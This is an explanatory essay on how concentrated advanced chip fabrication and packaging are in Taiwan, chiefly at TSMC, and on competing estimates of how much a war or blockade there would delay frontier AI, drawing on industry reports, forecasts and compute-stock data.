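# Taiwan's Concentration of Advanced Chip Fabrication and the Timing of Frontier AI

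## Advanced chip fabrication and Taiwan's share of it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), headquartered in Hsinchu, Taiwan, makes only chips that other companies design. Its customers include nearly every company that designs processors for training artificial intelligence (AI). Most of its factories are in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory and that has frequent earthquakes. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI processors at once.

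Companies train frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, on very large numbers of these processors. People disagree about whether losing Taiwan's output would delay better models by years or hardly at all. They also disagree about whether TSMC already slows AI down by building too few factories, and whether governments could use their control over chips to determine how fast AI advances. The answers depend largely on how companies make chips and how much of that work they do in Taiwan.

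### From a design to a training cluster

A chip is a set of tiny electronic circuits on a piece of silicon. Logic chips do calculations, and memory chips store data. An AI chip is a logic chip that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, with memory placed close to it. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples.

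Work on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU starts in the United States, where the company's engineers use specialised software to lay out many billions of transistors, the switches that do the calculating. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), a report for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), estimates that American companies earned 51% of chip-design revenue in 2022 and 68% of revenue from design software and ready-made circuit blocks. Design relies far more on engineers than on buildings. An earlier report for the same two bodies (Varas, Varadarajan et al., 2021) estimated that design accounted for 53% of the industry's research spending in 2019 but only 13% of its capital spending, while making the wafers accounted for 64% of capital spending.

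Nvidia sends its finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. The foundry makes them in a fab, a factory that builds chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines coat the blank wafer with insulating and conducting material and then with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine uses ultraviolet light to copy one layer of the circuit pattern onto the film. Chemicals or gases eat away whatever the film leaves exposed, and bombarding the wafer with ions changes how the exposed areas conduct electricity. Similar steps add the metal links between transistors. The fab repeats the cycle hundreds of times, in rooms kept free of airborne particles half a micron or larger. Varas and colleagues count between 400 and 1,400 steps in all. An average wafer takes about 12 weeks and an advanced one 14 to 20, so a fab that finishes advanced chips in late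 December started them in August or September.

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that work with it.

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, after a length in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The number once measured part of a transistor. It is now only a label, but a smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and so a more powerful chip. Logic chips are usually considered "advanced" if they are made on a node below 10 nm. Blackwell is made on a 4 nm process, which TSMC counts as part of its 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. So is the rival MI300 series from AMD, another American designer.

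AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary working memory in a tall stack beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Taiwan matters much less for HBM than for processors. Three companies supply essentially all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States.

Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit. In ordinary packaging, a factory cuts up the wafer, seals each chip in a protective shell and adds contacts. Connections between chips packaged this way are too slow for AI, which needs the processor and memory to exchange data over thousands of very short wires. Advanced packaging places them side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring and mounts the assembly on a base. TSMC's main method is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC does most of this work itself,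 while ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also package and test AI chips.

The finished units go onto boards, the boards into servers and the servers into data centres, where fast networks join tens of thousands of AI chips into a cluster that can train a single model. This stage is concentrated in the United States, which had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, as the Taipei Times reported from the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index. American companies own the chip designs and the clusters but depend on Taiwan for the steps in between.

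### Why one company makes them

This arrangement is fairly recent. According to BCG, the United States led the world in advanced logic technology until 2018. The number of companies competing has since fallen. The Hoover Institution counted three with fabs able to make chips below 10 nm at commercial scale: TSMC, Samsung and the American company Intel. Two other large foundries, United Microelectronics (UMC) of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries of the United States, had chosen not to invest in making such chips. As of 2022, China's largest foundry, SMIC, had generally not sold chips below 10 nm, with the possible exception of one for mining cryptocurrency.

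Cost explains much of the decline in the number of companies making advanced chips. Varas and colleagues estimate that one advanced logic fab costs about $20 billion, compared with $13 billion for a new American aircraft carrier. The owner has to recover that money from the wafers the fab processes, so unused capacity raises the cost of each wafer. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process 40,000 wafers a month and its owner spreads the cost over five years. At full capacity, the fab would process 2.4 million wafers in that time, and each would have to cover about $8,300 of the cost of the building and equipment. At half capacity, each would have to cover about $16,700. Power, chemicals and staff would be additional costs.

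The foundry model helps keep fabs full. A company that makes only its own chips needs those chips to sell well to keep its fabs busy. A foundry makes chips for other companies, so it can use the same machines for phone chips one year and AI chips the next. Because it sells no competing products, customers can also show it their designs without helping a competitor. TSMC built its whole business on this model. Samsung also takes outside orders, but it sells its own phones and chips, and Intel made chips mainly for itself for most of its history.

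Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters more for AI than for almost anything else because AI chips are so large. The simplest yield model that engineers use assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, so the chance that a chip has no fatal defects is *Y* = e^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose one fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.2. On a phone chip of one square centimetre, the first fab gets a yield of 90% and the second 82%, a gap that a discount could cover. On an AI processor of eight square centimetres, the yields are 45% and 20%. A wafer holds about 60 processors of that size, so the first fab gets about 27 good ones from each wafer and the second gets 12. Real yields are higher, since designers include spare circuits and can sell a chip with a few dead blocks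 as a slower model, but a modestly lower defect rate still makes a big chip much cheaper to produce.

Foundries bring *D* down by running wafers, finding out why chips failed, and adjusting some of those hundreds of steps. Running more wafers helps a foundry learn faster, and the better yield attracts more customers, whose orders let it run still more wafers. A newcomer with the same machines needs large orders to improve its yield, but it has to persuade customers to place them while its yield is still poor.

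Suppliers and engineers have gathered around the fabs too. Varadarajan and colleagues describe wafer fabrication as exerting a "pull" on the rest of the industry and give cases from Taiwan. ASML opened a centre there to support TSMC by training people on its extreme ultraviolet machines. Entegris, an American materials company, was building a $500 million plant in the southern city of Kaohsiung to supply wet chemicals and polishing slurries for advanced nodes. The pull has limits, because makers of the light-sensitive film for extreme ultraviolet lithography weigh the risk of leaking their methods, and of worse quality, if they produce far from their home plants. Most of the leading materials companies have their headquarters in Japan, the United States and Europe, and Taiwan's fabs depend on imports from all three.

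Of these reasons, yield and the trust of customers probably matter more than money once a company has enough money to compete. Samsung has had the money, ASML's machines and years of practice, but it still lost ground to TSMC. Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, reported estimates by TrendForce, a market-research firm in Taipei, that Samsung's foundry sales fell 3.9% in 2025, to $12.6 billion, while TSMC's rose 36.1%, to $122.5 billion. This happened during an AI boom, when chip designers had good reason to look for a second supplier. Any plan to replace Taiwan's output by spending would need to account for yield and customers' trust as well.

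### What the percentages measure

The handful of percentages quoted on this subject differ in date, in whether they describe a place or a company, and above all in what they are a share of, but writers treat them as interchangeable.

The most familiar figure for Taiwan's share of chips below 10 nm is 92%. It appears to come from Varas and colleagues, who wrote in April 2021 that all of the world's manufacturing capacity at those nodes was in Taiwan (92%) and South Korea (8%). They described this as the current split, but the surrounding figures in their report use 2019 data. SIA (2021), in a report that December, also gave 2019 as the year for the related claim that all of this production took place outside the United States.

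The 92% figure is about seven years old and describes a tiny industry. Only 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 was below 10 nm, so a single new fab can move the shares by many points. The industry was also a generation behind what AI now uses, since TSMC did not begin large-scale production at 5 nm until 2020. The fabs counted had not yet made any of the processors on which companies train frontier models today. The figure also measures capacity, meaning the wafers that fabs could process, rather than actual output. The report it comes from argued for $50 billion of American subsidies to spread production out, which is no reason to doubt the number but may help explain why it has been cited for so long.

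In a newer count published by the same two bodies, Varadarajan and colleagues gave Taiwan 69% of capacity below 10 nm in 2022 and South Korea the other 31%. They forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032 as fabs opened elsewhere. The 69% figure, cited with its date, is the one to use for Taiwan's share of advanced capacity. It is 23 points lower than the figure for three years earlier, even though TSMC was expanding during that time. Samsung was also adding capacity, but some of the drop may come from a difference in method, since the newer count drew partly on data from the US Department of Commerce.

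Node labels also make these shares harder to interpret. The 2022 count shows no US capacity below 10 nm, although the Hoover Institution lists Intel among the companies able to make such chips. The boundary depends partly on what a company calls its process. The sub-10 nm category also includes both Samsung's 8 nm lines, a refinement of its 10 nm process, and TSMC's 3 nm lines. South Korea may therefore have a third of the world's "advanced" capacity without being able to make close to a third of the world's frontier AI chips.

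TSMC's share of foundry revenue is a more recent but less relevant statistic. Chang and Huang cite TrendForce's estimate of 69.9% for 2025, up from 64.4% in 2024. The share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Foundry revenue covers chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and household appliances. It excludes companies that manufacture their own chip designs, and therefore most of Intel's output and nearly all memory. The share also depends on prices. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped slightly less than in the previous quarter, but its revenue rose 2% because customers were paying for its more expensive 3 nm process.

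Taiwan's share of wafer capacity at the newest nodes in 2022 and TSMC's share of foundry revenue across all nodes in 2025 were both about 70%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures measure different things.

TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue from nodes at 7 nm and below in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025). The share was 77% in the second quarter of 2026, with 33% from 5 nm, 30% from 3 nm, 11% from 7 nm and 3% from the new 2 nm process (TSMC, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached 79%, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). These percentages measure how much TSMC relies on advanced chips for revenue, not its share of the world's advanced output. Not all of those chips are for AI, since the same production lines also make Apple's phone processors. "High-performance computing", the category that includes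 AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it is broader than AI.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that TSMC alone does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. Akimitsu scores each layer of AI's supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, and HBM 4,174, which is between the scores for two and three equal firms. Cloud computing scores only 1,410. The packaging score is 90 squared, so it is only as reliable as the 90% estimate. That estimate also covers only advanced packaging. Counting packaging and testing of every kind, Varadarajan and colleagues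 found that Taiwan and mainland China together had a little under 60% of the world's capacity.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips. "High-end" has no agreed meaning, and the figure could be a share of units, wafers or dollars. It would be well above the last published count of Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nm, but it is close to what other sources report for AI chips. According to the Taipei Times, the Stanford AI Index describes TSMC as making nearly all advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300X.

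| Share | Date | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 18% | 2022 | World wafer capacity, chips of all kinds | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Taiwan, 92% | 2019 | World capacity below 10 nm | Varas and colleagues |
| Taiwan, 69% | 2022 | World capacity below 10 nm | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| TSMC, 69.9% | 2025 | World foundry revenue, all nodes | Chang and Huang |
| TSMC, 72.5% | Q2 2026 | World foundry revenue, all nodes | Focus Taiwan |
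| 7 nm and below, 79% | Q3 2026 | TSMC's own wafer revenue | Nordqvist |
| TSMC, about 90% | 2026 | Advanced packaging for AI chips | Akimitsu |
| TSMC, "nearly all" | 2026 | Advanced AI chips | Taipei Times |

The figures that matter most for frontier AI are TSMC's shares of AI chip production and of the packaging those chips need. But TSMC also runs an advanced fab in Arizona, so Taiwan's share of AI processors must be somewhat lower than TSMC's. That fab would only help during a stoppage in Taiwan if its wafers could be packaged elsewhere, because wafers that had to cross the Pacific for CoWoS packaging would be held up too. The 69% figure is a starting point for estimating how much advanced capacity would remain in a stoppage, once someone has worked out how much of South Korea's 31% could make AI chips.

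### From Taiwan's output to AI capability

If Taiwan's fabs stopped, there would be fewer wafers and so fewer new AI chips. Compute (the amount of calculation available for AI) would then grow more slowly, which would slow gains in what AI can do. People who disagree about the outcome usually disagree about one particular step in this sequence.

The link from wafers to AI chips looks the tightest. Each AI chip needs a processor, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of the three limits output. If the supply of processors fell by 90%, the supply of AI chips would fall by 90% too, even if South Korea made as much HBM as before. Paying more would do little at first. Akimitsu points out that an upstream input such as packaging is a small part of the final product's cost, so a sharp rise in its price barely matters to the buyer, but losing it stops production. The dispute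 here is over how much supply would survive outside Taiwan and how many years it would take to build the rest.

If the supply of new AI chips stopped, those already in data centres would keep running. The AI Index, as reported in the Taipei Times, puts AI computing power at the equivalent of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a 2022 GPU used as the common unit, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about 70% of the compute at the end of any year. Another year of such growth would bring the stock to about 56 million H100 equivalents. Without new chips, it would stay near 17 million and slowly shrink as chips wore out. Expectations about a stoppage differ partly because some people focus on the compute that would remain, while those who expect a long delay focus on the 39 million H100 equivalents that would not be added.

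A model's capability depends on more than compute. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. These gains multiply, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the methods has the same effect as quadrupling the compute alone. Better methods could therefore keep AI advancing for some time on a fixed stock of chips, if researchers can keep finding them. Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over whether they can, because testing a new method also takes compute.

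A shortage of chips can also slow AI in peacetime, if TSMC builds fewer fabs than AI companies would be willing to fill, or if a government restricts who may buy the chips or the machines that make them. For a stoppage, a forecaster also has to estimate the probability that it happens. A stoppage that would delay some level of AI by three years, and has a one-in-ten chance of happening before that level arrives, delays the expected date by less than four months.

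## The view that losing Taiwan's fabs would delay frontier AI by years

People who expect a long delay think money and machines alone could not replace Taiwan's fabs, because the fabs depend heavily on the experience of their engineers and suppliers. They expect new AI chips to stay scarce until another workforce gained that experience. Some also expect a stoppage to cause an economic slump, which would leave AI companies short of money as well as chips.

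### Engineers, suppliers and the 15-year estimate

In 2022 Jordan Schneider, who writes a newsletter about China and technology, asked Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, what would happen if Taiwan stopped making chips. Breckenfeld said that Google and Amazon would stop building new servers, "so you only have the chips you already have", and that cloud computing would basically stop growing.

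Breckenfeld accepted that other countries could build fabs in a few years if all went well, but he doubted that the fabs would work properly once they opened. TSMC closely guards the methods behind its high yields. If its engineers could not or would not work, someone else would have to rediscover those methods, and he thought this would leave the world "a decade behind, at least". Khan added that TSMC's know-how is hard to transfer even in peacetime. An engineer sent from Taiwan to fix a problem in Arizona spends two days travelling and arrives jet-lagged, and video calls are a poor substitute for being in the room. Being near suppliers matters too, because ASML keeps teams beside TSMC's fabs.

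Yadav and Reason made a similar case around 2023, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might keep its chip industry out of China's hands. They wrote that ASML's machines might not run well for even a day without skilled people to look after them. They also wrote that AI would suffer more than most uses of chips, because training a frontier model on general-purpose processors would cost orders of magnitude more than on AI chips.

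Schneider went further than either of his guests. He and Pradyumna Prasad wrote that replacing Taiwan's industry would take trillions of dollars and that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. They gave no calculation for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the size of Taiwan's industry, which had only 18% of the world's wafer capacity in 2022. They started from the claim that TSMC makes over half of the world's semiconductors, but that was roughly its share of foundry sales at the time.

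Production could fall as far as Schneider and Prasad expected only if fabs elsewhere stopped too. Schneider argued that they would, because Samsung and Intel could not make chips without Taiwanese inputs that would take years to replace. That may be true of some materials. But Khan pointed out that many of the suppliers' employees in Taiwan are not Taiwanese and could take their expertise to fabs in other countries after a delay.

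Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade is more plausible than the 15-year estimate, at least for the newest nodes, but it predates TSMC's production in Arizona. Mickle's February 2026 New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, reports that the Arizona factory has produced Nvidia's first US-made AI chip. The chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Even so, some of the know-how that Breckenfeld feared losing is now in Phoenix.

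### War as one of ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) quantified the risk in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can learn to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and its judges had put the chance at between 10% and 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a physicist who had advised chip companies, was an engineer at OpenAI.

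They listed ten conditions for AGI by 2043, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
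| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that there is a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance that war delays AGI past that date, and therefore a 70% chance that it does not.

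Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 75% is high partly because they saw many ways an invasion could end TSMC's supply to American AI companies. Taiwanese, American or Chinese forces might sabotage the fabs, or fighting might destroy them by accident. The staff might refuse to work, or foreign suppliers might cut off gases, spare parts or software. Even a quick and bloodless takeover might only redirect the chips to Chinese buyers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because the fabs need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. His point is a good reason to doubt that the chips would keep coming if the buildings survived.

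One reader objected that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC and had recently made GPUs for Nvidia. Why should AGI be impossible without TSMC? Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had never assumed that it was. AGI was feasible without TSMC, he wrote, but would probably come a few years later, because moving production would take several steps:

1. Nvidia bids for space in Samsung's fabs.
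2. Samsung works out which of its existing contracts it can get out of.
3. Engineers from both companies rework the GPU designs to fit Samsung's process, which has different rules about what can go where on a chip.
4. Samsung makes new masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine copies onto the wafer, and starts production.
5. Samsung fixes early manufacturing faults and raises the yield.
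6. Samsung and others build more fabs, because TSMC's other customers need somewhere to go too.

Some AI chips would arrive after the fifth step, but Nvidia would not return to its previous volumes until after the sixth. Samsung's entire foundry business earned about a tenth as much as TSMC's in 2025, so winning every bid there would replace little of Nvidia's lost supply. Sanders also expected companies to hesitate to build new fabs while they waited to see whether the conflict would spread.

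Sanders thought Nvidia would struggle with the first step in 2023, because Apple earned far more and could outbid it. Nvidia has since become the world's most valuable company, so it might well outbid Apple now. But Sanders also imagined a 2035 in which a rich Nvidia already filled much of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's, and so would have nowhere to move its production.

Sanders's "few years" is a much smaller claim than Schneider's 15, and the list of steps makes it the more convincing of the two. It also weakens the 75%. In the same exchange, Sanders gave a delay of a few years roughly even odds of pushing AGI past 2043, if AGI was due in the last five or ten years of the period. Replacing 75% with 50% raises the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 80%. (The original figure also covered nuclear war, which could do more damage than the loss of TSMC.)

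Taiwan has little effect on the final 0.4%. Without the war condition, the total would still be under 0.6%, and the first three conditions alone bring it below 4%.

### The objection to multiplying

Multiplying the probabilities of ten uncertain conditions will give a small number, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew. They named two ways such a calculation can go wrong. It can ignore other routes to the same result, or it can use probabilities that don't account for the earlier conditions having been met. The statistician Nate Silver made the second mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, and so a 2% chance overall. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is clearly stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth is better than 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both errors.

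Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that AGI could still arrive by 2043 even if a war happens, so multiplying the chances that nothing goes wrong gives too low a probability. Sanders could reply that the 70% already allows for wars that cause no fatal delay. Christiano's other objection is harder to answer. He saw the war figure as one reason to expect AGI later, rather than as a separate event that has to go well, and he thought a fair list would also include reasons to expect it sooner. He agreed that disruptions usually slow technology.

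Multiplying probabilities can understate the overall chance even when each estimate is right. Suppose there are 100 possible futures in which all the technical problems have solutions in time. In 50 of them, AGI is on course for 2032, early enough that no shock would delay it past 2043. In the other 50, it is due in 2041, and each of five possible shocks has a 30% chance of delaying it past 2043. For any one shock, a forecaster would correctly estimate an 85% chance that it will not delay AGI past 2043. Multiplying the five estimates gives 44%. But AGI arrives on time in all 50 of the early futures and in about 8 of the late ones, so the right answer is 58%. The mistake is using 85% for every shock. If the first few shocks have not delayed AGI past 2043, it is more likely to be in one of the early futures, so the chance that the next shock will not delay it past 2043 is higher than 85%.

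Multiplying would be fair if AGI could arrive only late in the period. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed something close to this, writing that AGI would most probably come near the end of the period if it came at all. Their war estimate therefore depends heavily on their view of how fast AI would improve, and that view is now out of date.

They argued that early AI would do little to speed up AI research. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal they ran on, and chips helped engineers design better chips, but neither led to a sudden jump in growth. They also thought that companies would need years to learn to use AI well. Three years later, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. The 2043 forecast is still unresolved, since no AI can yet do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost. But 2041 is no longer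 a sensible default date for a forecast about war to start from.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders told readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to substantially cut the estimated chances of it being derailed. Spread evenly over 20 years, their 40% chance of a severe war comes to about 12% in any five-year period. Faster AI progress therefore leaves less time for a war to interrupt it, but does not make lost fabs easier to replace.

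### Forecasts that leave war out

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have given war too much weight. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, posted on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2026, complains that many forecasters ignore it. The main example is the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very quickly in 2027. The group's overall forecasts don't mention a conflict over Taiwan. In another scenario the post cites, China blockades the island only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

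The contributor thinks China could easily act sooner, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its leaders have wanted Taiwan for decades, and Xi Jinping, who was 72 at the time, may want to take it in his lifetime. The contributor says it is reasonable to leave such shocks out of a model, but that forecasters should tell readers they have done so and estimate how likely the shocks are.

This seems right, and the omission may be easy to miss because it barely affects the median date, which is what forecasters usually quote. Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI is 2031, and they give a 15% chance to a war that would delay it by four years. Including the war would move the median by months. It would have a much larger effect on the chance that AGI arrives after 2035, which is the number someone planning for a slow outcome needs.

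Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, objected that the post was misleading when it said the group now expected AI to take off in the 2030s. The contributor changed the line to say that only some of them did. The correction matters because, as the contributor admits, the post's argument is weaker for anyone who is confident that takeoff will come before 2030.

The contributor found two estimates of the delay. One was that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other was Schneider's 15 years. The contributor called for proper modelling of how a war would affect AI, and guessed that the United States might keep much of its lead in compute because China also depends on Taiwan's chips.

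### The route through money

A stoppage could also delay AI by causing an economic slump. In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House encouraged American chip companies to study what would happen if they lost access to Taiwan. The Semiconductor Industry Association hired the consulting firm McKinsey, whose confidential report, first described by Mickle, estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. The American decline would be twice that of the 2008 recession. Many of the largest technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses would break down.

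Chip companies were still seeking federal subsidies at the time, so an alarming number suited them. But SIA kept the report for its members, and many of them went on buying from Taiwan. More importantly, outsiders cannot check McKinsey's method.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in the first year, close to its January 2024 estimate of $10 trillion. It assumes that factories using chips would cut production in line with the chips they lose. In a blockade, makers of advanced electronics outside China would lose 60% of their output and makers of cars and home electronics 30%. In a war, the figures would be 75% and 65%. The model then adds lost trade and a shock to financial markets.

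| Estimate | Event | World output | US output | China's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey for SIA, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | −11% | −16% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War lasting a year | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade lasting a year | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |

McKinsey's scenario is the most similar to the blockade, but its estimate of the American loss is more than three times as large. The estimates also change quickly. By June 2026, Bloomberg's estimate of the world's loss in a war was a little over 8%, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). At the low end, AllMind's *Taiwan conflict 'catastrophic' for China* summarises a German Marshall Fund report that cites an estimate of $2–3 trillion from the research firm Rhodium. Any of these losses would mean a severe recession, but the estimates are too rough to be accurate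 to a decimal place.

None of these figures measures the effect on AI spending, which could fall much further than the economy as a whole. Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis "could trigger a larger financial shock than our model implies", because share prices and investment in the United States depend so heavily on optimism about AI. That exposure has grown since the January 2024 analysis, reprinted as The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, when TSMC's 20 largest customers had a stock market value of about $7.4 trillion. Two years later, its ten largest were worth $14 trillion. AI spending now also supports whole economies. Taiwan's economy grew by almost 14% in the first quarter of 2026, its fastest growth since 1987, according to Bloomberg Government's *Economic Crosscurrents Mount as Energy Shock Meets AI Wave* (2026).

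A crash would hit AI companies unevenly. Those that depend on investors' money would struggle to pay for researchers and computing. The owners of data centres might do better than expected, because nobody could build competing ones and every working AI chip would become more valuable. A depression would not necessarily stop research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that American patent applications fell by over 40% in the Great Depression and took until the 1960s to recover, but that people still invented plenty in the 1930s. They give depressions only a 5% chance of derailing AGI. They list depression separately from war, although a war over Taiwan would be one of the most likely causes of a depression.

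The slump would add to the delay from lost chips mainly if it stopped companies from building new fabs. A shortage of money to buy chips matters little while there are none to buy, so the delays from lost money and lost chips should not simply be added together. Suppose replacing Taiwan's output takes three years and lenders stay away for two. If governments pay for the fabs and construction starts at once, the slump ends before the new chips arrive and adds no delay. If construction has to wait for the lenders, replacing the output takes five years in total.

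Lost investment could matter most after a short blockade. Bloomberg Economics expects that fabs left idle but intact could resume exports within months. Investors might take longer to return after a collapse in AI shares, in which case TSMC would have chips to sell before its customers could afford them.

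## The view that AI would keep advancing without new chips from Taiwan

Breckenfeld said a stoppage would leave companies with only the chips they already have. People who expect AI to keep advancing accept this but think those chips could do far more for research than they do now. They also expect other foundries to supply some new chips. A few suspect a war would bring in so much government money that powerful AI would arrive sooner.

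### How many chips are already running

The research group Epoch AI tracks AI chips using company accounts and analysts' estimates. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if data centres take three months to install a delivery, or about 12 million if they take six. Stanford's figure of 17.1 million, reported in the Taipei Times, is close to the 16 million estimate. Because installation takes months, the number of running chips would keep growing for a few months after deliveries stopped.

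All of these figures are now old. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, last updated in November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If that rate holds through 2026, buyers will have received about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of December. Yearly sales give a similar total. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would add another 33 million. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, so 50 million is a rough figure. Even so, a stoppage today would leave the world with perhaps three times as much compute as the Stanford figure suggests.

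Very little of the world's installed AI compute is near Taiwan. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. In a long shortage, those owners would decide who got the chips when contracts ran out, and Google trains competing models. OpenAI has some protection because it reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts and keeps the same chips for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

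According to Epoch AI, the chips would last several years, though people in the industry dispute the exact figure. Most chips are too new to settle it, because when the stock grows 2.6 times a year, chips less than two years old supply about 85% of the compute. Some evidence comes from Meta, which reported that faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the training of Llama 3 about 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. A restart or repair fixes some faults, so the loss was probably smaller. Even at 9% a year, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

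Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. If there were no newer chips to buy, companies would have much less reason to retire the old ones. Some old chips already stay in use for a long time. Nvidia launched the A100 GPU in 2020, and Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's count of known clusters, still lists about 41,000 of them, along with about 461,000 GPUs from the later Hopper generation.

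Wear would therefore matter little for the first few years. The main loss would be growth in compute, and on this point the optimists' case is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI considered what would happen if frontier labs' compute grew more slowly from about 2029, and saw no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall". It reasoned that constant spending would still add chips every year, that the chips would still improve, and that companies could research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute. A stoppage would largely remove the first two reasons.

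The third reason would still apply. A fixed stock of chips does the same amount of calculation every month, so a lab that trained one model for a year would use four times as much compute on it as a lab that trained for three months on the same chips. But it would also wait nine months longer for the result, and it could lengthen its training runs this way only a few times.

### Moving chips from customers to research

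Labs use much of their compute to answer customers' requests (inference). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, with training counted as research. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which worked from press reports. OpenAI could therefore roughly double its research compute by turning off ChatGPT and its other products, and Anthropic could increase its own by about two-thirds by doing the same.

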